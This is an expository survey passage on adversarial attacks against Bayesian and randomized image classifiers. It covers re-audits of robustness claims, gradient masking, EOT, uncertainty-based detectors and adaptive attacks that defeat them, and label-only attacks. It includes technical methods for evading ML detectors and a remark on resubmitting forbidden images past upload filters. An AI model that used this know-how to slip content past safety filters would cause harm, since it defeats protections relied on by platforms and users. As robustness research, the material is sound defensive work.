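Under PGD, every Bayesian network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Feng and colleagues consider the differences insignificant, and all the accuracies are below the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 they attacked a larger network, ResNet-18, trained with each method except HMC, which is too slow at that size. The Bayesian versions kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, again with no significant advantage over the ordinary network.

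A one-step attack such as FGSM is a poor basis for ranking networks by robustness, because it measures how well a single large step happens to work on each network. In the FGSM columns for MNIST, function-space inference looks 16 times as robust as variational inference over weights, but the two are indistinguishable under PGD.

The Fashion-MNIST results also help test whether different budgets explain the gap, since they use the same budget of 0.1 as the 2020 experiment. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% under PGD with HMC and 91.6% with variational inference, compared with 6.73% and 5.50% in the newer results. The networks differ in design and the newer attack took more steps, but neither difference seems likely to account for 75 points or more.

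Standard budgets may be so large that every undefended network fails, which would hide a modest Bayesian advantage, so Feng and colleagues repeated the tests at smaller budgets with a range of priors, learning rates and training times. Robust accuracy varied a lot with these settings and with the random seed, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage at any budget. Blaas (2021) had also found no difference between an HMC network and an ordinary one on the two digit-sized datasets, in a thesis that Feng and colleagues credit as the first negative evidence.

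The evidence on HMC is limited to small networks. Feng and colleagues tested a network with about 100,000 parameters and leave open how larger ones would behave. Their appendix describes an HMC run on only 10,000 MNIST images that reached about 96% accuracy on clean images, but their results list 99.26% for the 100,000-parameter network. The lower figure matches the network in their rerun of the 2020 experiment, so the appendix may describe that network instead.

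They accept the theorem in its infinite limit and dispute only the experiments. The original authors do not appear to have published a reply.

### How to test a Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues turned these failures into advice for evaluators. An attack on a random or averaged classifier should target the loss of the average prediction, with the softmax applied once. Evaluators should fix normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics of the data, at their trained values, but leave random components such as dropout on. They should also check that the gradients never fall to zero before the attack has changed the label.

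If the network withstands the attack, the next step is to raise the budget until the network fails, and to look for signs of masking if it doesn't. The evaluator can then attack a deterministic network built from a few fixed posterior draws, and try AutoAttack if PGD still fails. The attack should also suit everything the system does with its output. A system that rejects uncertain inputs needs an attack on its uncertainty too, and Feng and colleagues found that such systems also fail.

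Monitoring the gradients would probably have revealed the fault in the 2020 experiment within minutes. The comparison with random signs was already enough to reveal it, if interpreted differently.

### Newer figures from the original team

In their longer paper, Bortolussi and colleagues replaced the table of attack results. They dropped the random attack and added an ordinary network for comparison, along with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack (CW). All the networks have one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The attacks average the gradients of 50 draws, with budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. In per cent:

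| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

These results look more credible. PGD now does more damage than FGSM on every network, and the claimed robustness is smaller. The variational network on MNIST keeps 51% accuracy under PGD, compared with the 94% reported in the 2020 paper at the same budget. But the HMC network still loses only about five points under attack, while the ordinary network loses 65.

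The audit may not apply to these figures. They come with a different code repository from the one in Feng and colleagues' listings, so the double softmax and the zero gradients may be gone. The attack formula still averages loss gradients, which is the weaker method. The CW result adds less evidence than it seems to, because all three attacks use the same kind of averaged gradient and would all fail if it were uninformative.

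The gap could also be real but have little to do with averaging. A Gaussian prior centred on zero favours small weights, and a network with small weights responds less to each pixel. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that narrower priors made a Bayesian network more robust but less able to fit the data. The HMC network fits this pattern, since its clean accuracy on MNIST is seven points below the ordinary network's. An ordinary network with an equally strong penalty on large weights would be a fairer comparison, but nobody seems to have reported one.

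One could easily settle the dispute by fixing 50 draws from the HMC network and running AutoAttack on their average at a budget of 0.1. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, would be the most informative part of AutoAttack. Bortolussi and colleagues still claim robustness to attacks with and without gradients in the journal version of their paper, accepted in March 2024.

### Attacks that do not use the network's own gradient

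The claim about gradient-free attacks is based on tests with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from queries. For each pixel, ZOO slightly raises and lowers the value and compares the outputs, so estimating the gradient for an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries. Bortolussi and colleagues chose ZOO because it has worked on networks that hide their gradients. They report that it was much less effective on Bayesian neural networks than on ordinary ones, and that networks trained with HMC were the most resistant.

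This is weaker support than it sounds. ZOO avoids faults in the code that computes gradients, but it still works only if the output changes when a pixel does. If it compares probabilities that have rounded to 0 and 1, both queries return the same number and the estimated slope is zero, as with PGD. The attack strengths also differed, because Bortolussi and colleagues reused the settings from their large comparison, where they had chosen a different strength for each training method according to its average robustness. A direct comparison of the three methods would need the same attack strength for all of them.

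Another way to avoid the gradient is to make adversarial images on a different network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks against Different Types of Attacks* (2021), Pang, Cheng and co-authors made such images on a deterministic network and tried them on Bayesian ones, which resisted well. This gives some evidence about attackers who know nothing of the Bayesian network, but an attacker who has its weights would attack it directly. A second deterministic network would also resist many images made for the first, since Carlini and Wagner had to strengthen their examples before they transferred between ordinary networks. Without a comparison to a second deterministic network, the result doesn't show that Bayesian averaging caused the resistance. According to Feng and colleagues, Pang and co-authors also released no code, so the test is hard to repeat.

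Bayesian averaging can help the attacker. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot see the target network and builds a substitute for it. They argue that whether an attack transfers depends fundamentally on uncertainty about the target's weights, so they build the substitute by sampling approximately from the posterior over weights. A perturbation that fools many plausible networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

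This approach depends on the networks sharing a gradient direction that survives averaging. If the cancellation in the theorem were nearly complete in practice, averaging over the posterior would leave an attacker with noise, and a single network would be a better stand-in for the target. The two lines of research therefore lead to opposite predictions about the same average, although the low-compute approximations used for transfer attacks are far from the theorem's exact posterior.

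### Robustness from adversarial training

Some Bayesian networks resist attack because their designers trained them on attacked images. In 2018, Liu, Li and co-authors proposed Adv-BNN, which combines adversarial training with variational inference. They reasoned that randomness in the weights would make the training more effective, and they reported better robustness than with ordinary adversarial training.

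According to Feng and colleagues, Zimmermann's (2019) comment on Adv-BNN showed that its robustness shrinks considerably when the attacker averages gradients over weight draws, even though this is a weaker form of averaging. They add that the remaining robustness may have come entirely from the adversarial training.

Separating the two effects requires four networks: an ordinary one and a Bayesian one, each with and without adversarial training. Feng and colleagues compared the two types without adversarial training and found no difference. With adversarial training, the limited evidence suggests a small effect at most. Uchendu and co-authors (2021) trained Bayesian networks on attacked images and observed small improvements. Doan and co-authors (2022) noticed that the Adv-BNN recipe can make the posterior collapse, so that all the draws are nearly the same network, and added a term based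 on information gain to the training objective to prevent this. A collapsed Bayesian network is in effect an ordinary adversarially trained one, so its robustness is not evidence that averaging helps.

Feng and colleagues object that Bayesian adversarial training does not approximate the posterior for the original model and data. An ordinary posterior is conditioned on a fixed training set, but adversarial training alters each image with an attack that depends on the network, so the data change with the weights. The objection does not matter to someone who only wants a robust classifier. But if it is right, these methods gain robustness by changing the inference, so their success is not evidence that Bayesian inference itself protects a network.

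*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* answers the objection by including the attacker in the model as a random channel between the clean image and the one the network receives. One version takes a single PGD step and adds Gaussian noise. Another mixes several attacks with different settings to imitate a less predictable attacker.

The tests use variational networks and L2 budgets. They include 50-step PGD, PGD+ (Feng and colleagues' attack on both the label and the uncertainty), and an attack that maximises the network's uncertainty. These are stronger tests than most earlier Bayesian defences faced. But the mixed channel contains PGD and PGD+, so the tests of that version partly repeat its training. Testing it with a kind of attack the channel leaves out, such as Square Attack, would better measure its robustness to unforeseen attacks.

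### Claims and attacks since the audit

In 2025, researchers disagreed on whether the vulnerability of Bayesian neural networks was still an open question. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) assumes the vulnerability and develops attacks on Bayesian regression, where the output is a distribution over numbers instead of a label. The attacks estimate their gradients by sampling. The experiments range from linear regression on synthetic data to a Bayesian neural network, and compare the new attacks with a single-step attack modelled on FGSM over a range of perturbation budgets. The paper repeats each experiment several times and reports error bars for the randomness of the attack, which few of the earlier studies did.

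*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) still bases robustness claims on FGSM and PGD. It compares an ordinary network, an ensemble, a Bayesian network and a random-set network, which assigns belief to sets of classes as well as single classes. On MNIST, the Bayesian network had the higher accuracy under FGSM at small budgets but dropped sharply at larger ones. The example images go up to a budget of only 0.05, a sixth of the usual 0.3. A lead that disappears at larger budgets is to be expected from Feng and colleagues' tests, in which results at small budgets depended heavily on seeds and training settings.

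The random-set network's accuracy stayed consistent as the FGSM budget grew, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* describes the network as circumventing the attack. It may do so only by masking its gradients, since a flat accuracy curve is one of the standard signs of masking. An attack with random signs, the test from 2020, would be a good first check because it needs little compute.

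## Experiments on rejecting attacked inputs by their uncertainty

A classifier that an attacker can fool might still be useful if its uncertainty is high when it is wrong. If a Bayesian network mislabels an attacked image but its posterior draws give conflicting predictions, the system can reject the image and pass it to a person. This is a weaker guarantee than labelling attacked images correctly. Gal and Smith's theorem offers this kind of protection, since it rules out only confident mistakes. For real networks, the protection fails if an attacker can change the label while keeping the uncertainty low.

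### Entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, here in bits:

H(p) = −[p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K]

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes share it equally. For a Bayesian network, it splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average entropy of the individual draws + I

The average entropy is called data uncertainty because it reflects how ambiguous the image itself is under each network. The second part, I, also called model uncertainty, is the mutual information that Gal and Smith use to measure disagreement between networks. Suppose we draw two networks. If both give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the total is 1 bit, all of it data uncertainty. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is model uncertainty.

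Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that model uncertainty is better for detecting attacks than the entropy of the average prediction. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy without being an attack, whereas the networks' predictions should differ on an image unlike anything in the training data. Smith and Gal assume that adversarial examples are unlike the training data because they lie off the data manifold. But they point out that an attack that makes the average prediction confident also lowers the model uncertainty, which cannot exceed the entropy of that prediction.

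A system can reject attacked inputs by refusing every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold τ. A lower τ catches more attacked inputs but also refuses more normal ones. Researchers often avoid choosing τ by reporting the AUC, the probability that a random attacked input has higher uncertainty than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### A dropout detector and its defeat

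Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, left dropout on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured the variance of the outputs. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance roughly approximates mutual information. Feinman et al. combined the variance with an estimate of how close the image's features lay to those of training images from the predicted class. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10, but it was trained and tested on examples from the same attacks.

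When an iterative gradient attack stopped as soon as the label changed, 83% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images had higher uncertainty than the originals. When the attack continued well past the decision boundary, only 4% did. This drop should have been a warning against relying on uncertainty to detect attacks, but the feature-density estimate still detected these images, so the combined AUC remained high.

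*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the dropout variance on its own. This detected 75% of the examples from their ordinary L2 attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. They then tried an adaptive attack that treated "detected" as an extra class to avoid, but the detector still caught 60%. The variance is computed from probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude, so no single constant balanced it against the size of the perturbation.

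Their next attack left the variance out of the loss. They fixed a set of dropout patterns and looked for a perturbation that made all the resulting networks predict the same wrong class. When the networks' predictions agree, their variance is small, so one perturbation fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Evading the detector did require larger perturbations. Their average L2 length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, though people could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, the usual budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 length of up to 1.74 on such an image. Carlini and Wagner call the detector the only one of the ten they tested that was "not completely broken".

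### Cats, dogs and clipped noise

Smith and Gal also tested photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, added dropout near the output and averaged 20 passes. The harmless images included both clean images and images with random noise. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 5/255, the AUC was 0.73 for mutual information and 0.07 for total entropy.

An AUC of 0.07 means that the network was nearly always more certain about attacked images than about harmless ones. A system could therefore reject inputs about which the network is too certain, but an attacker could respond by stopping the attack once the network's confidence reaches a normal level.

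Smith and Gal don't claim that dropout is a convincing defence. They attribute its weakness to its crude approximation to the posterior, and expect better approximations to make networks harder to fool. They say that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, but their table suggests otherwise. Every attack they tried changed the label more often with dropout on, and for the iterative attack above the rates were 90% with dropout and 76% without.

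Feng and colleagues found three faults in the code. The most damaging may have been that it clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they were on a scale of 0 to 255. This destroyed most of the picture, made the noisy images look alike, and gave them very low model uncertainty. The detector accepted them, and each acceptance counted in its favour.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose half of the harmless images are clipped and always score below the attacked images, and the detector cannot tell the clean half from the attacked images at all. Its AUC is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, about what Smith and Gal reported for mutual information.

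The code also left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network rescaled its activations using the statistics of each batch. Because the code processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, those statistics could reveal which group an image came from. The remaining fault, the double softmax, weakened the attack.

With the faults corrected, rejecting more images did not improve accuracy on the rest, and sometimes reduced it. Mutual information did no better than total entropy. Feng and colleagues report no corrected AUC, so the size of each fault's effect is unknown. They also ran a stronger attack, which first made the network misclassify images with dropout off and then lowered its uncertainty with dropout on. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

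### Low uncertainty as a condition of the attack

Later in 2018, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty an explicit requirement. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 length that satisfies

confidence in the wrong class at x + δ > 0.95, and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The experiments attacked Gaussian process classifiers, whose uncertainty varies more smoothly than a Bayesian neural network's and is therefore easier to optimise. Each classifier was trained on only 750 examples from two classes, such as the digits 3 and 8. The attack always changed the label, but the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

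Adding the uncertainty condition barely changed the size of the perturbation the attacker needed. The average rose from 0.029 to 0.030 on 3s and 8s and stayed at 0.053 on 1s and 9s. The resulting examples also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which often misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Examples made on an ordinary network tended to raise the Bayesian neural network's uncertainty when they fooled it.

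A year earlier, the same four researchers had reported more hopeful results in *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017), where even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. The later work's new condition on uncertainty probably explains much of the difference.

### PGD+

Feng and colleagues designed a similar attack, PGD+, for Bayesian neural networks. It takes 40 ordinary PGD steps to change the label, then 40 steps that lower the entropy of the average prediction p̄:

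x_next = Proj[x_now − α · sign(∇ₓ H(p̄(x_now)))]

Proj and α are as in PGD. The attack doesn't need the true label, because it starts from the network's own prediction.

The order of the stages matters because lowering the entropy of a clean image would usually make the network more confident in the correct label, whereas lowering it after the image has crossed the decision boundary tends to push the image deeper into the wrong class. Feng and colleagues found that PGD+ was a stronger attack than 80 steps aimed at either accuracy alone or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

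With two classes, plain PGD already removes much of the prediction's uncertainty. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.4 to 0.01 cuts the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.08. With ten classes, PGD can leave the probability spread over several wrong classes, and the entropy can reach 3.2 bits if all nine share it equally. The second stage of PGD+ then concentrates the probability on one wrong class.

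### Average selective accuracy

To score a detector, Feng and colleagues mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They reject the most uncertain 0%, 1% and so on up to 99% of the images, measure accuracy on the rest each time, and average the results to get the average selective accuracy. If the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, accuracy starts at 50%, and rejecting at random keeps it there. They give a score of 87.5% for a perfect detector and 12.5% for the worst possible one, which rejects all the clean images first.

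Those two limits are approximate because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the system rejects more images. A perfect detector that has rejected 25 of 100 images leaves 50 correct out of 75, or 67%, whereas the straight line gives 75%. The exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%. They make the attacks look slightly more successful, because 15.3% is already the worst possible score.

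The scores under attack, in per cent, were:

| Inference method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Variational, functions | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

Nearly all these scores are far below 50%, so the systems mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. Plain PGD caused this even though it does not target uncertainty. With FGSM, however, scores ranged from 62% to 89%, partly because the systems still labelled many attacked images correctly and partly because they stayed uncertain about the ones they got wrong. A detector tested only with FGSM can therefore look much better than it is. Feng and colleagues say that one of the early favourable studies, by Rawat and co-authors (2017),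 used only FGSM on MNIST.

### The HMC exception

Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail, with scores close to the minimum. This is true of nine of the eleven PGD+ results, but not the two for HMC. On MNIST, HMC still scored 60.2% under PGD+. PGD had fooled this network on almost every image, so failed attacks can't explain its 63.2% score under PGD. The network's uncertainty carried some information about which images were attacked.

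Smith and Gal's explanation predicts this, since HMC approximates the posterior best. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that HMC did better than the other methods on these measures. But HMC is still a poor detector. It scored well below the 84.7% that a perfect detector would score, and on Fashion-MNIST it scored below chance.

The attack may also have been too weak for HMC. Each attack step uses ten posterior draws, which may poorly approximate the 100 used for the final prediction if HMC's networks differ more than those of other methods. PGD+ is also not always the strongest attack, since it did slightly less damage than plain PGD on the dropout network for MNIST. Repeating the attack with all 100 draws would take little compute on a network this small, and would show whether HMC's advantage is real.

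### Making unfamiliar inputs look certain

Bayesian networks are also used to flag inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a picture of a shoe sent to a digit classifier. The attacker's task is easier here, because any confident label is enough. Feng and colleagues mixed normal test images with images from another dataset and altered only the unfamiliar ones, using PGD to lower the network's uncertainty about them.

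Without an attack, the MNIST networks scored about 84%, close to the highest possible score. Under attack, function-space inference fell to 15.5%, variational inference over weights to 18.0% and dropout to 20.0%. HMC again did best, with 47.2%. On CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, every method scored about 15.3%, which means the system would have rejected practically all the normal images before any of the altered ones.

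The effect depends on how the operator sets the threshold. If τ is fixed, the system treats normal images as before but wrongly accepts the altered ones. It starts rejecting many normal images only if the operator lowers τ to catch the altered ones, or always rejects a fixed share of inputs.

An attacker can also raise the uncertainty of normal images so that the system rejects them. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) did this to correctly classified images and made misclassified ones look more certain. Feng and colleagues note that this attack needs the true labels. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* concludes that Bayesian models have a larger attack surface than ordinary ones, because an attacker can target the whole predictive distribution as well as the label.

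### From a detector to a classifier

Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Tramèr showing that a robust attack detector can be converted into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes a lot of computation. This makes detecting an attack closer in difficulty to labelling the attacked image correctly than it sounds.

Such a conversion starts with a system that accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε/2 away. To classify x′, the converted classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the original system accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because x itself is in range. Any accepted image it finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

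The new classifier never refuses an input and withstands perturbations up to half as large as the detector's limit. A detector that worked in this sense on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would therefore give a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best of the ten RobustBench models mentioned earlier reached 71%, so Feng and colleagues want claims about detectors to be scrutinized as closely as claims about robust classifiers.

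The conversion does not prove that good detectors are impossible. It requires searching every image near x′, which is infeasible in 3,072 dimensions, so a practical detector could exist even if nobody can build a practical classifier of the same strength. The argument also applies only to detectors that withstand every perturbation within the budget. For example, the dropout detector caught 95% of CIFAR-10 attacks that were not designed to evade it, but nobody could use that result to build a robust classifier.

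## Attacks on classifiers that are random at every prediction

If a classifier draws new random numbers for every query, its decision boundary changes between when an attacker computes a perturbation and when the classifier labels the perturbed input. A perturbation that crosses the first boundary may stop short of the second or run parallel to it. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) shows how much this mismatch protects the classifier and how an attacker can reduce it.

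### The angle between the attack and the boundary

In their setting the classifier averages its class scores over a set of random draws, and the attacker computes the perturbation from a different set. Let m be the margin at prediction (the score of the true class minus the score of a rival), g the gradient of that margin, and δ the perturbation. If the scores are linear in the pixels, the margin after the attack is

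m − ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos α

where α is the angle between δ and the direction in which the margin falls fastest. To reach the boundary, the perturbation therefore needs a length of

m / (‖g‖ cos α)

If the two directions coincide, cos α is 1 and the attack has to travel the shortest distance to the boundary. At 60° it has to travel twice as far, and at 90° or more it never reaches the boundary.

Real networks are not linear, but Däubener and Fischer found that the formula still works for small perturbations. On 100 Fashion-MNIST images, the share it predicted would survive attacks of this size was close to the share that did. They also proved a version for curved boundaries, with an allowance for how fast the gradient can change. This allowance was so large that the guarantee covered almost no images at larger perturbations.

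Deterministic networks also benefit from large margins and short gradients. The angle matters only for random ones, and it depends on how much the gradient varies between draws. Suppose the average gradient has length 1 and each draw adds independent noise of length 10. With hundreds of pixels, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so an average over n draws has a part of length 1 along the true mean and a part of length 10/√n perpendicular to it. Its cosine with the mean gradient is

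1 / √(1 + 100/n)

| Draws per gradient | Cosine with the mean gradient | Perturbation length needed, relative to the exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

An attacker who uses one draw needs a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one that would work, which will usually exceed the budget. With 1,000 draws, the perturbation needs to be only 5% longer than the shortest. The noise makes the attack take about a thousand times as much computation, but the adversarial example still exists. PGD spreads this computation over its steps, because it makes new draws at each one. Däubener and Fischer point out that an iterative attack may therefore need only a few draws per step.

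### More draws at prediction

Averaging over more draws at prediction steadies the boundary, but in the example it doesn't change how far the attacker has to go on average. Suppose the attacker has used 100 draws. If the classifier predicts from a single draw, its gradient has a length of about 10 and a cosine of 0.07 with the attack. If it predicts from 100 draws, the cosine rises to 0.5, but the length falls to 1.41. The slope of the margin along the attack is the product ‖g‖ cos α, which is 0.71 in both cases, so the average distance is the same. Averaging more draws makes this slope less variable without changing its expected value.

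Däubener and Fischer tested this with attacks computed from 100 draws. On Fashion-MNIST they compared a Bayesian network with an infinite mixture (a network of the same design, also with random weights, that they trained for maximum likelihood) and with two networks that add Gaussian noise to the image. On CIFAR-10 they compared two dropout networks. The accuracies under attack, in per cent, were:

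| Network | 1 draw at prediction | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Infinite mixture | 44.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 36.2 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
| Dropout rate 0.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Dropout rate 0.6 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Only the infinite mixture changed by more than a point. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 79% to 86%, which probably explains the gain.

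Within each pair, the network with the more variable predictions was more accurate under attack. The infinite mixture's gradient varied three times as much as the Bayesian network's, and the mixture kept 48.0% accuracy compared with 36.5%. The formula predicts this for an attacker with a fixed number of draws, because the noisier network leaves that attacker with a worse gradient. A test that gives every network the same number of draws therefore favours the noisiest one, and Däubener and Fischer advise that different models may need different numbers of draws. The accuracies in the table also overstate robustness because they come from a one-step attack. More draws also made the 100-step PGD attack stronger.

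Däubener and Fischer conclude that an attacker can reduce the effect of randomness but never remove it, since even the exact mean gradient forms an angle with the gradient at prediction. This is true relative to an attacker who knows the draw in advance, but a fairer comparison is with a deterministic classifier that uses the mean scores. In the linear example, the deterministic classifier's gradient has length 1, and an attacker who follows the same direction against the random classifier lowers the margin equally fast on average. So once the attacker has enough draws, a linear random classifier is on average no harder to attack than the deterministic one.

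### EOT and the noise in diffusion models

EOT is the practical form of this averaging. Around 2018, several defences relied on random cropping, random resizing or randomly switched-off units. Their designers had tested them with attacks that computed each gradient from a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many draws. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this got around many of the defences in the white-box setting. EOT then became the standard test for random classifiers.

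Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that it is not enough for defences built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the incoming image, then uses the model to remove it before an ordinary classifier labels the result. Both adding and removing the noise can involve random numbers. Liu and Wei found that these random numbers caused about 170 times as much variation in the cleaned image as the differences an attacker could make to the input.

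They describe EOT as a transfer attack, meaning an attack made on one classifier and used on another. EOT attacks the average over all draws, but a single draw produces the label. To measure the effect, they fixed the random numbers in some experiments and left them free in others. The budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
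|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 67.2 |
| Made with one set of random numbers, tested with another | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| Fresh random numbers, without EOT | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Fresh random numbers, with EOT | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Same random numbers in attack and test | 23.7 | 29.5 |

The CIFAR-10 attacks are versions of PGD. The ImageNet attacks use an approximate gradient instead of differentiating through the whole diffusion process, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

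Perturbations made with two different sets of random numbers had an average correlation of 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best-aimed perturbation to only 0.17. Liu and Wei take this as evidence that EOT is still far from the optimal attack and that most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking.

The attacker in the last row of the table is more powerful, however, because they know the random numbers before the classifier draws them. No attacker without that knowledge could get a correlation near 1. If perturbations from two draws have a correlation of 0.08, the geometry of the earlier example implies that even a perfect average would have a correlation of only √0.08, or about 0.28, with the perturbation from any single draw. The measured 0.17 is what we would expect from averaging about six draws. This calculation is rough because PGD perturbations are not simple gradients,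 but it suggests that EOT with more draws would do better and still fall far short of the fixed-noise attack.

Another reason to think the EOT attack was too weak is that Liu and Wei's formula averages the loss gradients of individual draws, which is less effective than differentiating the loss of the average prediction. Against an attacker who can't predict the noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier's true robust accuracy is therefore probably below 59.3%, but 23.7% may be too pessimistic. The lower figure is the relevant one if a service reuses its random seed or draws its noise from a predictable generator.

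Liu and Wei also explain why a modest error in direction can make an attack fail completely. On a deterministic CIFAR-10 classifier, they mixed random perturbations with the adversarial one in varying proportions, keeping the length constant. As the adversarial share increased, accuracy on a typical image dropped abruptly, from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the range. They picture the successful directions as a small cap on a sphere, which an attack either hits or misses. On the diffusion defence, randomness gave less protection as attacks aligned better with the fixed-noise attack. But every attack with free noise had a correlation below about 0.2, so the curve between 0.2 and 1 is an untested prediction.

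### When one success is enough

Testers often measure a random classifier's robust accuracy with a single prediction per attacked image, which can hide a large difference between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers both score 80%. The attack always fools the first on 20% of the images and never on the rest, but for the second, every image has a 20% chance of fooling it at each query. If an attacker can submit each image ten times and needs only one wrong label, robust accuracy stays at 80% for the first classifier and falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for the second.

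How much a single wrong label helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can keep submitting it until it gets through once. Someone who alters a road sign gains much less from one wrong label, because a car's camera photographs the sign many times and the software can combine the results. Repeated submissions may work even without a perturbation, since a random classifier sometimes mislabels clean images that it usually gets right.

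A defender can limit the number of queries or store and reuse the answer for each image, although an attacker can bypass a simple store by changing one pixel imperceptibly. Averaging each prediction over many random draws makes repeated queries nearly useless, but gives the attacker an almost fixed decision boundary to attack.

### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker can also use repeated queries to attack a random classifier without access to its weights or scores. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues based one such attack, PopSkipJump, on HopSkipJump, a 2019 attack by Chen and co-authors that needs only the labels a deterministic classifier predicts.

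HopSkipJump starts from an image that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original by repeating three steps. First, it uses binary search along the line between the two images to find a point near the boundary. Second, it moves that point slightly in many random directions and checks the label each time. It adds the directions that give a wrong label and subtracts the others to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Third, it takes a step in this direction, into the region with the wrong label, and searches again from there.

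One wrong label can send the binary search to the wrong place. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed 5% of the labels at random on MNIST, the median size of the perturbation that HopSkipJump found grew from 0.006 to 0.022, measured as L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. With 10% of labels changed, it grew to 0.036. Querying each point three times and taking the majority label reduced this to 0.013, but more than doubled the number of queries. PopSkipJump's median stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels.

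Its search assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, with unknown centre, steepness and noise level. After each answer the attack updates a probability distribution over these three quantities by Bayes' theorem, and then queries the point whose answer should be the most informative. The estimated noise level also determines how many labels the next step needs. To estimate the perpendicular with an expected cosine of C on an image with d values, the attack needs about

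n ≈ (C²/α²) · (d − 1)/(1 − C²)

labels, where α measures how much one label reveals. This is the same trade-off between noise and draws as before. For a sharp boundary and labels that flip with probability ν, α is at most 0.80 × (1 − 2ν). An attacker who wants a cosine of 0.5 on a 784-pixel image then needs about 410 labels without noise, 640 if 10% of labels flip, 1,640 at 25% and 41,000 at 45%. The noise makes the attack more expensive, but stops it completely only at 50%, when the labels carry no information.

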